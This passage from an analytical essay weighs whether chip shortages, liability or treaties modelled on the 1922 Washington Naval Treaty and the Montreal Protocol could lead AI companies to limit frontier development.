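The shortage would also affect some companies more than others. OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion in its latest funding round, cut the target to $20 billion, and had raised about $15 billion by early December, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic had just raised several times as much. A company with plenty of cash has little financial reason to agree to a limit if it expects a weaker rival to slow down anyway. Even OpenAI had more than $100 billion at the end of September, enough to last two and a half years at the rate of spending it forecasts for 2027.

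The United States was the richest naval power in 1921, and it still agreed to stop building capital ships. But American taxpayers were tired of paying for the fleet, and the treaty held Japan to three-fifths of American tonnage. The richest AI company would need a comparable reason to give up its advantage, such as a fear that its own models were dangerous or that governments would soon impose harsher limits.

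A shortage could still make an agreement easier to reach by reducing what each company has to give up. If sales in the illustration fell from 25 to 12, profit would fall from 15 to 2, so an expected harm of just over 2 would justify a halt. Companies that were spending mainly to keep up with each other might even welcome a law that stopped all of them. But companies that expected sales to fall below 10 would have reason to stop without a law, unless they feared losing existing customers to a rival that carried on.

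Legal liability would differ from a shortage of chips or power because its cost depends on the harm a model causes. If a company in the illustration had to pay for all 16 of the expected harm, its expected profit of 15 would become a loss of 1, giving it a financial reason to stop. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, even when they have complied with safety laws. He and Mowshowitz agree that liability is not enough by itself. No company could pay for the worst disasters that people fear from AI, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it take the full harm into account.

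### Comparisons with the Washington treaty

Proposals for AI treaties have drawn on the naval agreement mainly as an example of how to write a treaty. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the Washington treaty's list of ships each country had to scrap. The draft would limit AI by the number of calculations used in training, because this is relatively easy to define and measure. The naval powers chose tonnage for a similar reason. But the AI draft aims to prevent a danger, and under it governments would restrict a profitable industry rather than cut their own spending. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also cites the 1922 treaty, along with nuclear arms agreements and the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

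The Montreal Protocol may be a closer precedent for AI on cost, because private companies made and sold the chemicals it restricted. Governments had to stop a profitable trade, and they justified this by the harm it was doing.

Checking compliance adds another difficulty. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified: a country must let others see enough to prove that it is obeying a treaty, but this may reveal weaknesses for them to exploit. AI companies face a commercial version of this problem. According to Mowshowitz, they have not given outside evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets. Battleships were easier to inspect because they sat half-built in shipyards for years, where foreign observers could count them.

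Writers who discuss cost directly have mostly compared the treaty with present-day military competition. War on the Rocks describes British politicians of all parties welcoming the American invitation as a way out of an expensive race, but also credits much of the treaty to American leadership. 19FortyFive calls it doubtful that the cost of weapons would now push the United States into a naval agreement with China, because the country has kept military spending high since the Second World War and can apparently continue to. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Tripartite Arms Control* reports a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons, that the domestic politics behind the 1922 agreement no longer exist.

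These writers discuss weapons that governments buy and that earn no revenue, so two of the three conditions of 1921 still hold for those weapons. If cost is unlikely to limit even them, it is less likely to limit AI, where a halt would also mean giving up sales.
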